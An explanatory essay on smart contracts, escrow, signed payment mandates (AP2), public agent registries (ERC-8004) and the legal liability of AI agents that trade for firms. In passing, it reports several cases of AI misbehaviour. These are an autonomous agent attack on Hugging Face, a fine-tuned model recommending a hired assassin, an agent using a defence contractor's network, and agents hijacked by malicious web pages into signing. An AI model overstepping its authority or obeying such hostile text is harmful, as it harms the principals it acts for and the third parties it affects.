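# Smart Contracts and Other Machine-Readable Institutions for AI Agents

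## What machine-readable institutions are and why AI agents need them

A machine-readable institution is a set of roles, rules, records and sanctions in a form that software can interpret and use. People already rely on institutions such as company registers, contracts, escrow accounts and courts. Interest in software versions has grown because AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions with little step-by-step human direction, have begun to buy, sell and hire on behalf of people and firms. The best-known example is the smart contract, a program that holds money or other assets and transfers them when the conditions in its code are met. Smart contracts usually run on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. Other machine-readable institutions don't need a blockchain, such as a signed statement of what an agent may spend or a register of the firms responsible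 for particular agents.

### A purchase between two agents

Suppose a wholesaler of garden tools needs 500 product descriptions translated from German into Portuguese. The owner tells an AI agent to get this done by Friday for no more than $200. The agent finds a translation firm whose AI agent quotes $180, and the two agents reach an agreement after exchanging a few messages that no person at either firm has read.

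Had the wholesaler's office manager telephoned the translation firm instead, both sides would have taken a good deal for granted.

| Function | What two human traders rely on | What stays open between the two agents |
|---|---|---|
| A known counterparty | A company name, a register entry, a voice on the telephone | Which firm, if any, stands behind the agent that sent the quote? |
| Authority to deal | A job title, a purchasing policy | May this agent spend $180, and may it spend it on translation? |
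| Agreed terms | A purchase order and the customs of the trade | Does "by Friday" mean the same thing at both ends? |
| Payment | An invoice, 30 days' credit, a card | Who goes first, the one who pays or the one who translates? |
| Proof of performance | Somebody reads a sample | Who or what judges 500 descriptions? |
| A forum for disputes | A complaints line, an arbitrator, a small-claims court | Where does a complaint go, and who has to obey the answer? |
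| A record | Emails, invoices, ledgers | Which log will both firms accept in a month's time? |
| A way to halt the deal | A telephone call, the bank's fraud department | Who can stop it if an agent errs or an attacker has taken control? |

A system can perform one of these eight functions very well and none of the others. Smart contracts, for example, often handle payment well but do not perform the other seven functions.

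In 2026, Unchained reported in *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract* that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and executed an agreement meant to work both as legal prose and as code. The claim comes from ClawBank and Shodai themselves, and a single announced deal provides little evidence about what happens when such a deal goes wrong.

### Agents, principals and institutions

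In law, an agent is someone who acts for someone else, called the principal. The wholesaler and the translation firm are both principals. Computer scientists use "agent" for the system that acts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making telephone calls or buying goods online. It distinguishes them from chatbots, which deal only with their user, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to incomplete instructions. An agent told to "get these translated by Friday" can fill in what its owner did not say, while a sorting program needs an exact specification.

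The usual starting point for defining "institution" is the work of the economic historian Douglass North. In *Institutions*, North (1991) called institutions "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic, and social interaction". These include formal rules, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal constraints, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. He thought people had devised both to reduce uncertainty in exchange. In his Nobel lecture, he also counted enforcement as a component. It is fairly easy to imagine software versions of the formal rules, but harder to imagine software versions of the customs that a great many trades depend on.

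Researchers on multi-agent systems were already working on "electronic institutions" before today's language models existed. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, presents these as a computational counterpart of conventional institutions for coordinating software agents.

### Readable, executable and unavoidable rules

People who call a rule "machine-readable" may mean that software can read it, that software can execute it, or that nobody can evade it. A rule can have any one of these properties without the others.

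A language model can read a website's terms of service in seconds, while internet users, as Chan and colleagues note, rarely read such terms. But publishing the terms does not enforce them. If they forbid resale and an agent resells, the website's owner has to notice the breach and then close the account or go to court.

A bank's computers can enforce a payment limit that an AI agent can't read. Suppose the wholesaler's bank refuses card payments above $500 a day. Its computers apply that rule to every payment, whether or not the customer knows about it. But the bank shows the limit on a web page designed for people, so the agent may not discover it until a payment fails. The limit also applies to only one card, so an agent with access to a second card from another bank can spend $400 on each.

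Anyone can inspect the code of a smart contract on a public blockchain, though authors often publish only the compiled instructions, which few people can follow. The network's computers execute the code, and money held in the contract can be taken out only according to its rules. Those rules cover only that money, so they don't apply when two agents settle by ordinary bank transfer.

Whether an agent can evade a rule depends on the rule and on what surrounds it. Security engineers call it complete mediation when every action of a given kind must pass through the mechanism that checks it. A spending rule meets this condition if the agent has only one account and that account applies the rule, but not if someone also gives the agent a card that isn't subject to the rule. A machine-readable institution doesn't have to meet this condition, or even execute anything. For example, a register of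 firms and their agents doesn't block any actions, but a seller can use it to find out where to send a bill.

### Szabo's vending machine

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, coined the phrase "smart contract" well before blockchains existed. Szabo (1996), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as a set of promises in digital form, together with the protocols by which the parties perform them. He called them "smart" because they could do more than paper contracts, and added, "No use of artificial intelligence is implied."

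Szabo's example of a primitive forerunner of the smart contract is the vending machine. It takes coins and gives out change and a product by a simple mechanism, with no shopkeeper present. A thief could break it open, so it is secure only if the cash inside is worth less than the trouble of getting at it. Szabo wanted to build contractual terms into all sorts of valuable property, so that anyone who broke the contract would lose more than they gained. He called this proactive security, in contrast to reactive security, in which a court or an enforcement agency acts after the breach. The vending machine also has a limit that Szabo did not dwell on. It can ensure that a coin buys a chocolate bar, but not that the bar is fresh.

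Szabo expected contracts to keep relying on third parties. He listed four aims of contract design: the parties should be able to observe each other's performance; they should be able to prove performance or breach to an arbitrator; outsiders should learn and control no more than they must; and the terms should be enforceable with as little actual enforcement as possible. These aims conflict, because proving a breach means showing an outsider the evidence. He therefore kept both intermediaries, who take part in the performance, and arbitrators, who settle disputes about it, and asked how to make the best use of them while revealing as little to them as possible. He also warned of "smart fine print", meaning actions that the software takes without a party's knowledge. His example was a supermarket till that may link a customer's name to her purchases in a database without the customer or the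 clerk knowing.

### How a smart contract holds $180

Present-day smart contracts rest on a few pieces of machinery that need explaining.

A digital signature uses two mathematically related numbers called keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. Whoever has the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but the public key doesn't reveal the private one. Szabo thought "digital stamp" or "digital seal" would have been a better name, and compared it to the chop, a carved wooden block that people in many Asian countries press onto a document where others would sign. A chop is hard to copy, but anyone who gets hold of a private key can copy it easily. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody used the key, but not who used it or whether they meant to sign. If a malicious web page fools the wholesaler's agent into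 signing, the signature is still valid. Szabo also pointed out that keys are not necessarily tied to identities and that tying them is harder than it looks, which is why identity registers are used.

A blockchain applies such signatures to a shared record. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* contrasts it with a public paper register kept at city hall. Every computer that runs the blockchain software keeps a copy of the ledger, and there is no central authority. To change an entry, a user broadcasts a signed instruction, called a transaction. The computers check the signature, agree on the order of transactions by a common procedure, and each update their own copy. If an operator alters a single copy, it no longer matches the others, and the other computers ignore it.

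The asset transferred on this ledger is usually a token. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to keep its price fixed, most often at one US dollar, typically by holding reserves and promising to redeem it. For an agent with a dollar budget, a stablecoin is more practical than a currency whose price swings daily.

Now the wholesaler's agent can put 180 stablecoin tokens into a small escrow program, escrow being money that a third party or a program holds until agreed conditions release or refund it. The program has three states:

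- **Funded.** The program holds the 180 tokens. The seller's agent can look at the ledger and see that they are there.
- **Released.** If the buyer's key signs an approval before the end of Friday, the program sends the tokens to the seller.
- **Refunded.** If Friday ends without an approval, the program sends the tokens back to the buyer on request.

With balances written as (buyer, program, seller) and network fees left out, the contract begins at (0, 180, 0) and can end at (0, 0, 180) or (180, 0, 0). The code allows no other outcome and no reversal, so the buyer cannot spend the same tokens elsewhere in the meantime, and the seller cannot collect and then block a refund. On this point, the firms have to trust the code, the network and the secrecy of their own keys, but not each other. On most blockchains, a program does not run automatically when a deadline passes, so somebody has to send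 a transaction that asks for the refund.

Execution therefore guarantees only changes to the program's own ledger. If the network works and the code is correct, the 180 tokens will move as the rules provide. The program cannot establish that the translations exist or are in Portuguese, that the agent that signed the approval was working properly, or that the stablecoin's issuer will pay out a dollar for each token next month. If the translation firm delivered excellent work on Thursday but the buyer's agent never signed, the program would still run as written and refund the buyer. To make payment depend on the quality of the work, the two firms would need an oracle, a mechanism that supplies the contract with facts from outside its blockchain, and they would have to trust it.

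### The institutions that markets presuppose

All of this covers only payment and part of the record. The case for building the rest starts with *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), which argues that markets function well only when many legal rules support them. A voluntary trade already assumes property law, which determines who owns the goods, and contract law, which makes the promise binding. A trade made through a representative also assumes agency law. Firms exist because corporate law creates them. Regulators correct market failures with taxes, fines, licences and disclosure duties, and private groups keep records of past conduct or run clubs that can expel cheats. The paper notes that such private arrangements did much for the growth of long-distance trade before the regulatory state existed. Even legal identity is an invention. In ancient Athens, a man had to be a registered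 citizen to own land or have a contract enforced in court.

Hadfield and Koh's central point is that these regimes were built "by and for human agents". They conclude that digital institutions will have to be built that can structure and adjudicate transactions for AI agents.

Employment and commercial law can handle a human buyer whose instructions are as vague as the wholesaler's. Hadfield and Koh argue that these institutions don't extend easily to AI agents, because machine learning produces systems whose goals are opaque even to their makers. Developers build agents to pursue objectives, and Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behave much like the rational actors of economics textbooks. But "even though AI agents are optimizers," they write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." In another experiment they cite, researchers fine-tuned a language model to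 insert security holes into code, and the model also began recommending a hired assassin to a user with marital troubles, which nobody had trained it to do.

The other half of the argument is that instructions leave gaps. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not say what should happen in every circumstance, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. Hadfield and Koh see the same problem with AI agents, since a developer cannot write down a reward that covers every case and a user cannot write down every preference. Their standard example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform with a $100,000 investment, which leaves out almost everything that matters, including what the agent must not do. People who work together fill such gaps from shared norms. The garden-tool wholesaler, for example, would not think to tell an office manager that the translator should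 not invent safety warnings. Hadfield and Koh think there is too little evidence to assume that AI agents fill the gaps in the same way.

If agents buy slightly the wrong things, their principals lose out much as if they had made the mistakes themselves. Prices may also stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh say this won't happen if each buyer is too small to move the price and if the agents' mistakes are independent of one another and average out to zero. The second condition looks doubtful where thousands of buyers use copies of the same model, because the copies are likely to err in the same direction.

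Bryan, an economist who published a comment on the chapter, accepts that agents could matter a great deal. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), he ranks the challenges of deploying them. Explaining the task and making sure that the agent really attempts it are technical problems, and he considers them easier. The harder problems are dealing with other agents, getting access to information that people may prefer to keep private, and getting permission from partners, vendors, customers and regulators. He asks how anyone knows that an agent represents a given party, who signs a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than a human can understand, and whether the signatory should be liable for it. He compares the situation to that of a farmer in 1885, who would eventually benefit from the motor vehicle in the form of the tractor, but only after ploughs, repair mechanics,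 grain silos and larger farms had followed. He expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years, because institutions are slow to change.

Bryan's position is closer to Hadfield and Koh's than it seems, since both call for legal means of linking an agent to an owner. But Hadfield and Koh think the scarce thing is knowledge of how agents will behave, while Bryan thinks it is organisations' willingness to change how they work. If Bryan is right, a technically perfect escrow program may go unused because no finance department will approve it.

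Existing law also covers more than a quick reading of either text might suggest. The wholesaler and the translation firm are companies with addresses and bank accounts, and if they are in the same country, a court can hear their dispute whether a person or an AI agent wrote the messages. Existing law is least useful when a seller cannot tell who an agent is acting for, when the sum is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, or when a thousand deals have gone through before anyone checks them.

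### Rules outside the agent

Chan and colleagues regard training more reliable agents as useful but insufficient. They argue for also building what they call agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with the world. They compare it to road safety. Even where driver training is good, countries still install traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, because these affect all drivers, including those who learned badly.

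Whoever trains the wholesaler's agent has no influence over the translation firm's agent, which may come from another developer and run on another model. The translation firm also can't inspect the wholesaler's agent to see how well it was trained. Attackers can still manipulate trained agents with hostile text, so companies may want assurances beyond the developer's word before they let an agent spend money. Chan and colleagues mention certification, insurance and links to a legal identity as possible assurances. Infrastructure can also supplement training. For example, a certification scheme could warn agents against dealing with counterparties that lack certain safeguards, much as web browsers flag sites without an encrypted connection.

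They sort the infrastructure by function. Attribution, which covers the first two rows of the table above, ties actions and properties to a particular agent, its user or another party. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with counterparties, and includes communication protocols and ways of making binding commitments. Response infrastructure detects and remedies harm, for example by reporting incidents or undoing transactions.

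Smart contracts belong to the second group, as commitment devices. Many human commitment devices depend on threats or social norms, and it is unclear how reliably a language model will respond to, for example, the threat of a lawsuit. A program that already holds the money works regardless of the model's response. Chan and colleagues therefore expect software-based devices to be more fruitful in the short term, and they see no need to modify the core technology for agents. One agent can write a contract and put it on a blockchain, and the other can check it, just as two people could. However, many deals depend on physical facts, such as the condition of a building, and smart contracts do not apply to these deals without a reliable digital connection to those facts.

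Commitment can also do damage. An agent that misunderstands its user may lock up funds for something the user never wanted, a mistake that is worse if the funds are hard to release. Chan and colleagues propose infrastructure for commitments, but they also propose rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, much as banks reverse fraudulent payments. The two can conflict, because a seller who has been promised final payment will not welcome rollbacks, and merchants may find it hard to plan around orders that can be undone. Easy reversals might also make users careless about supervising their agents, which Chan and colleagues would address with insurance premiums and deductibles.

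The need for such arrangements has become more concrete since 2025. The newsletter AI Frontiers cites the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously in 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says work on the necessary protocols and standards is still at an early stage. Chan and colleagues suggest one compromise between final and reversible payments that two firms could adopt without waiting for a standard. The firms' agents would trade on the condition that the payment is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. The firms would have to choose the monitor and agree to accept its finding before any money moved.

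## Who an agent is and what it may agree to

Before the translation firm accepts the $180 order, it may want to know four things about the agent that sent it: which software is acting, which principal the agent represents, what that principal authorised, and how the agent has behaved before. A seller can know one of these without knowing the others. For example, it may be sure that an agent runs on a reputable developer's model without knowing who will pay, or it may know the buyer's name but not whether the buyer wanted any translations.

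A cryptographic key doesn't establish any of the four by itself, since a valid signature proves only that somebody used the key. A person can sign with a key that supposedly belongs to an agent, and a developer can replace the agent's model without changing the key. Anyone can quickly generate a new key without giving a name. The holder can use the same key to sign an order for 500 translations or 500 lawnmowers. A key has a history only if other people have recorded what its holder did, and the holder can abandon that history by making another key.

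Designers therefore attach other records to keys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol attaches the principal's instructions, and a proposed blockchain standard called ERC-8004 attaches a public register entry and customers' ratings.

### A signed mandate, step by step

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to the payments company Eco. According to AP2's documentation, the protocol is needed because today's payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, so they cannot verify that a user authorised an agent to make a particular purchase. AP2 is built around the mandate, a signed, checkable statement of what a principal has authorised an agent to do.

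AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers two situations. If the wholesaler's owner is present, the owner sees the final order and signs it. If not, the owner signs a set of limits in advance and the agent signs the final order. In the second situation, the translation purchase would go like this:

1. The agent turns the owner's request into two draft "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate limits what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate limits how it may pay.
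2. A confirmation screen, which must run on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the owner these limits, and the owner signs them. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent settles the order with the translation firm, which signs a description of it: 500 texts, German to Portuguese, by Friday, for $180.
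4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this one order. Each contains a hash of the firm's description, meaning a short cryptographic fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the text.
5. The company that holds the owner's payment details checks the Payment Mandate against the owner's limits and releases a payment credential. The translation firm checks the hash and the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this order.
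6. The firm and its processor return signed receipts, whether they accept the mandates or reject them.

Deterministic code must carry out every check, even at a firm whose sales agent is a language model, because AP2's designers treat any such agent in the chain as a potential attacker. If the two firms later have a dispute, they can compare the mandates and receipts, recompute the hashes, and show what the owner approved, what the agent signed and what the seller offered.

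A mandate is good evidence of an agent's authority. It is weaker evidence of who the principal is, because that depends on how the seller connects the owner's key to the owner. AP2 allows either the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers, which somebody has to maintain. A mandate provides no evidence about the agent's past conduct or about its software, since any program could hold the agent's key.

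The first step is the most fragile, because the agent drafts the limits that the owner signs, and the specification does not cover how the agent determines what the owner wants. An owner who sells in Lisbon and signs a limit reading "Portuguese" has also authorised Brazilian Portuguese. The confirmation screen protects the owner against tampering with the mandate, but not against approving it without reading it.

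An agent might also try to use one open mandate for several orders. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again until it has received a rejection. But AP2's designers treat the agent as a possible attacker, so this rule protects the owner only if one of the checking companies keeps a record of which mandates the agent has already used.

Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover an agent passing its mandate to another agent, and it leaves dispute handling to others. Lumar, a company that assesses whether websites are ready for AI agents, recorded that Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, in April 2026, but found no verified third-party production deployment as of 28 July.

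### A public register of agents

A mandate helps a seller judge a buyer's agent, but the wholesaler's agent also has to choose among translation agents it has never dealt with. To address this, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes separate registers for identity, reputation and validation on Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs smart contracts.

The identity register gives each agent a number and a transferable token. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. Whoever owns the token controls the entry and may sell it. The standard published by Ethereum includes the caveat that cryptography can tie the file to the entry but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

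An entry also doesn't have to name a principal. An operator can volunteer some evidence, for instance by placing a file on a web domain to prove control of it. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the guide to an adapted copy of the contracts, describes this optional check. The wholesaler could then trace the domain to a company. In the developer forum thread on the proposal, *ERC-8004*, one participant objected that the standard is really a registry of service endpoints, the network addresses where software answers requests. This is a fair description of what the register can prove.

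In the reputation register, customers post numeric ratings of an agent, with labels for what they measure and an optional file of evidence. The text that Ethereum publishes requires each agent to authorise its reviewers in advance and limits scores to between 0 and 100. The contracts now in use do neither, and reject only ratings from the agent's owner and operators.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

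| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
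| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Some of the empty entries are harmless. People may reserve a number before they launch a service, and platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. But the count of registrations is a very poor measure of how many agents are offering a service.

Reviewers use the same rating field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, and the contracts fix no units, so a plain average of the ratings means little. A single rating can also move the average to any target. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* brings the average to *t*. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. The contracts would have accepted a single rating of about −155,000, which would have brought that average to zero.

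A limit of 100 on each rating would stop that trick, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average by adding perfect scores. Under that limit, an agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* needs *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect scores, rounded up, to reach an average of *t*. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more to reach 90. The median agent needed only one, costing a few cents at most. The standard's drafters expected buyers to count only reviewers they had reason to believe, rather than trust the raw average, and expected services that rate the reviewers to develop around the register. Xiong and colleagues found that such services do not yet exist.

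The study's figures for coordinated reviewers are uncertain. It flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from a common source, as a sign of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. But one company may fund accounts for people who are otherwise unconnected. The near-total absence of payment evidence is a more solid finding. The sums were also tiny (the median agent on Base had received 70 cents), and the study did not investigate whether anybody had lost money through a false score. A buyer's agent could still lose a lot because, as *AgentValve* (2026) points out, a reputation score doesn't limit how much an agent pays when relying on it.

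The validation register is meant to supply better evidence. An agent's owner asks a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator posts a result from 0 to 100. Because the owner picks the validator, the buyer must still decide whether to trust that choice. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation register on any of the three main networks, and Chain.Love's guide describes that part of the standard as still under revision.

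### Copies, replacements and fresh starts

Both systems attach their records to a key or an entry number, as if each belonged to a single agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that agents are such distinct units. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action of an AI system to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts the systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the one that misbehaved.

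They explain the second task with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as one of them prospers, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, and only punishing both will work. So a penalty has to be designed around what the wrongdoers want, and with software it's hard to tell which agent has which goals.

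Suppose the wholesaler runs a thousand copies of its agent. If they all share a private key, an outsider can't tell which copy signed, and an attacker who hijacks one copy can sign for the rest. If each has its own key and its own $200 mandate, every mandate may be valid while the total comes to $200,000, which may be more than the wholesaler has. The number of copies matters less to the sellers than the fact that a single debtor is behind them all. A public register doesn't help much in counting distinct agents. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half of the total, and the entries don't show how many different systems lie behind them. In the thick sense, the thousand copies are one agent if each wants the job done, and a thousand if each wants to do it itself. Arbel and colleagues note that nobody can yet read this reliably from a model's internal workings.

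Replacing the model overnight causes a different problem. The key still works, the mandate is still valid, and the register still displays a year of good ratings, but those ratings describe software that no longer runs. The published text of ERC-8004 has no required field for the model, and a seller could misstate it anyway. Selling an entry causes the same problem. The contracts clear the payment address and the new owner has to prove control of a new one, but the ratings stay with the entry's number. Thin identification works better here, because the translation firm is still the one that took the money even if it changed its model on Tuesday and delivered nonsense on Friday.

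ERC-8004 does not allow ratings to be deleted; a reviewer can only mark one as withdrawn. But an agent's owner can escape a bad record by abandoning the entry and registering a new one. If a bad record costs the agent $50 in lost orders and a new entry costs much less, the owner saves money by starting again. Careful buyers then have to treat every newcomer as a possible cheat who has re-registered, so honest newcomers have to accept lower prices or small first orders. Falsified records do similar damage, because a buyer who cannot tell bought praise from earned praise has to discount both.

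Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per account, for example by grouping accounts that share a source of funds or an attested identity. Fraudsters would then need a new company or accomplice each time they start over. These are harder to obtain than a new key, but a determined fraudster can still obtain them.

Permanent records also expose honest traders. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) warns that ERC-8004 leaves a public record of who dealt with whom, which can't be deleted. The wholesaler's competitors might learn from this record that it is about to start selling in Portugal. The paper proposes letting an agent prove a claim about itself, such as an audit score, without adding to the record. This protects trade secrets, but the more a system hides about past dealings, the more buyers depend on whoever issued the credentials.

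### Who answers for a surprising purchase

Sellers can use registers and mandates to identify the person or company behind an agent. What that party is responsible for is a legal question, and it is hardest to answer for purchases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the wholesaler's owner tells the agent, "Get us ready to sell in Portugal, and keep it under $5,000," and signs a mandate whose only limits are that sum and a date. The agent infers that a bankrupt Portuguese retailer's old customers still visit its site, so it spends $4,800 on the web address, which nobody at the wholesaler would have thought of buying. The seller is honest and transfers the address.

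One rule would hold the registered person or firm responsible for everything its agent does, and it has much in its favor. The wholesaler chose the agent, wrote the vague instruction and would have kept any profit. It could have signed a narrower mandate, whereas the seller couldn't have known that the purchase was unwelcome. Sellers would have to check only the register and the mandate, and no principal could avoid a bill by deliberately staying ignorant of what its agent was doing. Registration could also be stricter for larger purchases. A seller might accept an email address for a $5 order but require a company number and proof of funds for a $5,000 one.

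Arbel and colleagues accept that principals must be traceable but think this isn't enough. A principal may be abroad, dead or insolvent. Even a solvent one can't watch every decision, since the point of using an agent is to avoid doing so, and holding people liable for what they couldn't have prevented deters nothing. This objection is strong when agents injure strangers, as in their main example, where a household's agent is told to speed up the internet connection and ends up using a defence contractor's network. The objection is weaker in the case of the web address. Somebody has to bear the $4,800 whether or not that deters anyone, and of the two innocent firms, the wholesaler was better placed to prevent the mistake.

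Under agency law, the principal's liability would depend on whether the agent had authority. Common-law courts find actual authority if the agent reasonably believed that the principal wanted the deal, and apparent authority if the principal's own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe this. Courts would have to apply these tests to software by analogy. Actual authority fits badly because it depends on what the agent believed, but apparent authority fits well. The wholesaler signed a mandate for up to $5,000 on anything and the seller relied on it, so the wholesaler would probably have to pay. If the mandate had covered only "translation services", the seller of a web address could not have relied on it. Unlike a rule of total responsibility, agency law gives sellers a reason to read mandates and principals a reason to write them carefully.

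The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify where delegation to AI agents is likely to go wrong. An agent often knows things that its principal doesn't, has discretion over how to act, and may not be loyal. Principals usually manage these problems in human agents through well-designed pay, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale, and he calls for new infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability. In the web address example, the owner would need to see the purchase before the transfer, because even a perfect log read on Monday would not recover the $4,800.

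Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are less alarmed. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue, as Arbel and colleagues summarise it, that technical and commercial infrastructure already constrains agents substantially, and that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy agents. An agent can buy something only through other software, such as a shop's ordering system or a bank's payment interface, and the engineers who build that software can make it refuse an order, ask for confirmation or allow a cancellation. AP2's deterministic checks are one example. But the web address would pass all of those checks, because the order is genuine and within the limits. A confirmation step for unusual purchases might have caught it, if the engineers could define "unusual" for an instruction that mentions no particular goods. Better engineering should make such surprises rarer, but Desai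 and Riedl's position implies that the wholesaler is responsible for those that still happen.

Arbel and colleagues propose that the party on the agent's side of a deal be a legal person, which they call an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It would have human owners listed on a public register but AI managers, and it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its managers would hold a master key and could give other AI systems narrower permissions, for example to authorise purchases up to $100. Any action signed with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp could not argue in its defence that one of its systems had exceeded its instructions.

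This design is attractive because nobody has to count agents. A thousand copies of a model, or a replacement installed overnight, would act for the same A-corp and draw on the same assets. Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to guard the master key closely, because an AI system needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and a court can seize both from the A-corp. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, leaving those that behave like coherent agents with something to lose. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that lawmakers could require registration for access to markets and computing power.

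Their case depends on agents responding to legal penalties. They offer an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. But an agent can weigh a penalty only if it expects one. The agent that bought the web address thought the address was a bargain, so the threat of losing assets would not have deterred it.

How much the seller could recover would depend on the A-corp's balance. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owners lose no more than they put in. If the agent had agreed to pay in instalments and the A-corp had $1,000 left when the bill fell due, the seller would lose the rest unless a court made the owners pay. Courts sometimes do this when owners have left a company with too little money or used it for fraud. A careful seller would therefore want to see money set aside for the order before transferring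 the address.

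## How conditional payment lets agents trade without trusting each other

A buyer who pays before delivery may receive nothing, and a seller who delivers first may not be paid. Suppose the wholesaler's agent wants a list of Portuguese garden centres, with the duplicates removed and the addresses corrected. The cleaned list is worth $150 to the wholesaler, the price is $100, and cleaning it costs the seller $60. The two sides have never dealt with each other, don't expect to again, and won't go to court over $100.

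| What happens | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | $0 | $0 |
| Buyer pays and seller delivers | 150 − 100 = $50 | 100 − 60 = $40 |
| Buyer pays and seller doesn't deliver | −$100 | $100 |
| Seller delivers and buyer doesn't pay | $150 | −$60 |

If the buyer pays first, the seller can deliver and gain $40, or keep the money without cleaning anything and gain $100. A seller that cares only about money will keep it. The buyer's agent can predict this, so it doesn't pay. If the seller delivers first, the buyer can pay and gain $50, or refuse to pay and gain $150. The seller can predict that too, so it doesn't start. Neither gains anything, although the trade would have made them $90 better off in total.

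Some trust would be enough for the deal to go ahead. If the buyer thinks the seller will deliver with probability *p*, paying first brings an expected gain of 150*p* − 100, which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. A seller that delivers first needs to be at least 60% sure of payment. Expecting more business can also keep a seller honest. If each deal leads to another with probability *d*, and the buyer never returns to a cheat, an honest seller expects to make 40/(1 − *d*) in total, while a cheat makes $100 once. The honest seller therefore expects to make at least as much as the cheat when *d* is at least 0.6. But this works only if the buyer can recognise the cheat next time, and a seller can avoid recognition by making a new key in seconds.

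The two agents could also split the deal into ten instalments of $10, so that each risks only a small amount at a time. But half a dataset may be worth much less than half the price. And the agent that moves second on the last instalment has no reason to keep its side of the deal, so an agent that reasons backwards from there may not start.

### The same sale with escrow

Now suppose the buyer's agent puts the $100 into an escrow program that always checks correctly whether the dataset meets the agreed terms. If the seller delivers a good dataset by 18:00 on Friday, the program pays the seller. If not, it returns the $100 to the buyer.

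Once the program holds the money, the seller gains $40 by delivering a good file and nothing by staying idle. A bad file also earns nothing, and the seller loses whatever it cost to make. The buyer's agent can therefore expect the seller to deliver a good file, so it locks up the money. The buyer gains $50 and the seller $40, without either having to believe that the other is honest.

The deadline matters as much as the lock because, without it, a seller who does nothing could tie up the $100 indefinitely and might demand payment to release it.

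Escrow has costs, because the buyer can't use the money while it is held and somebody usually charges a fee. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) uses a 1.5% fee in a worked example of an escrow service for agents. At that rate, the seller of the dataset would pay $1.50 and gain $38.50. The trade is still worthwhile as long as escrow costs the buyer less than $50 and the seller less than $40.

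### Who can move the money, and when

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), still a draft, proposes a standard escrow program for jobs that agents do for one another on Ethereum. Each job has a buyer, a seller and an evaluator that decides whether the work is acceptable.

| State | Who can do what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The buyer or the seller can propose a price. The buyer can lock up the money or cancel. | The program holds no money, so nobody loses any. |
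| Funded | The seller can submit the work. The evaluator can reject the job, which refunds the buyer. | After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer. |
| Submitted | The evaluator can approve the work, which pays the seller, or reject it, which refunds the buyer. | After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer, even though the seller has submitted the work. |
| Completed, rejected or expired | Nobody can do anything. | The money has already gone to the seller or back to the buyer. |

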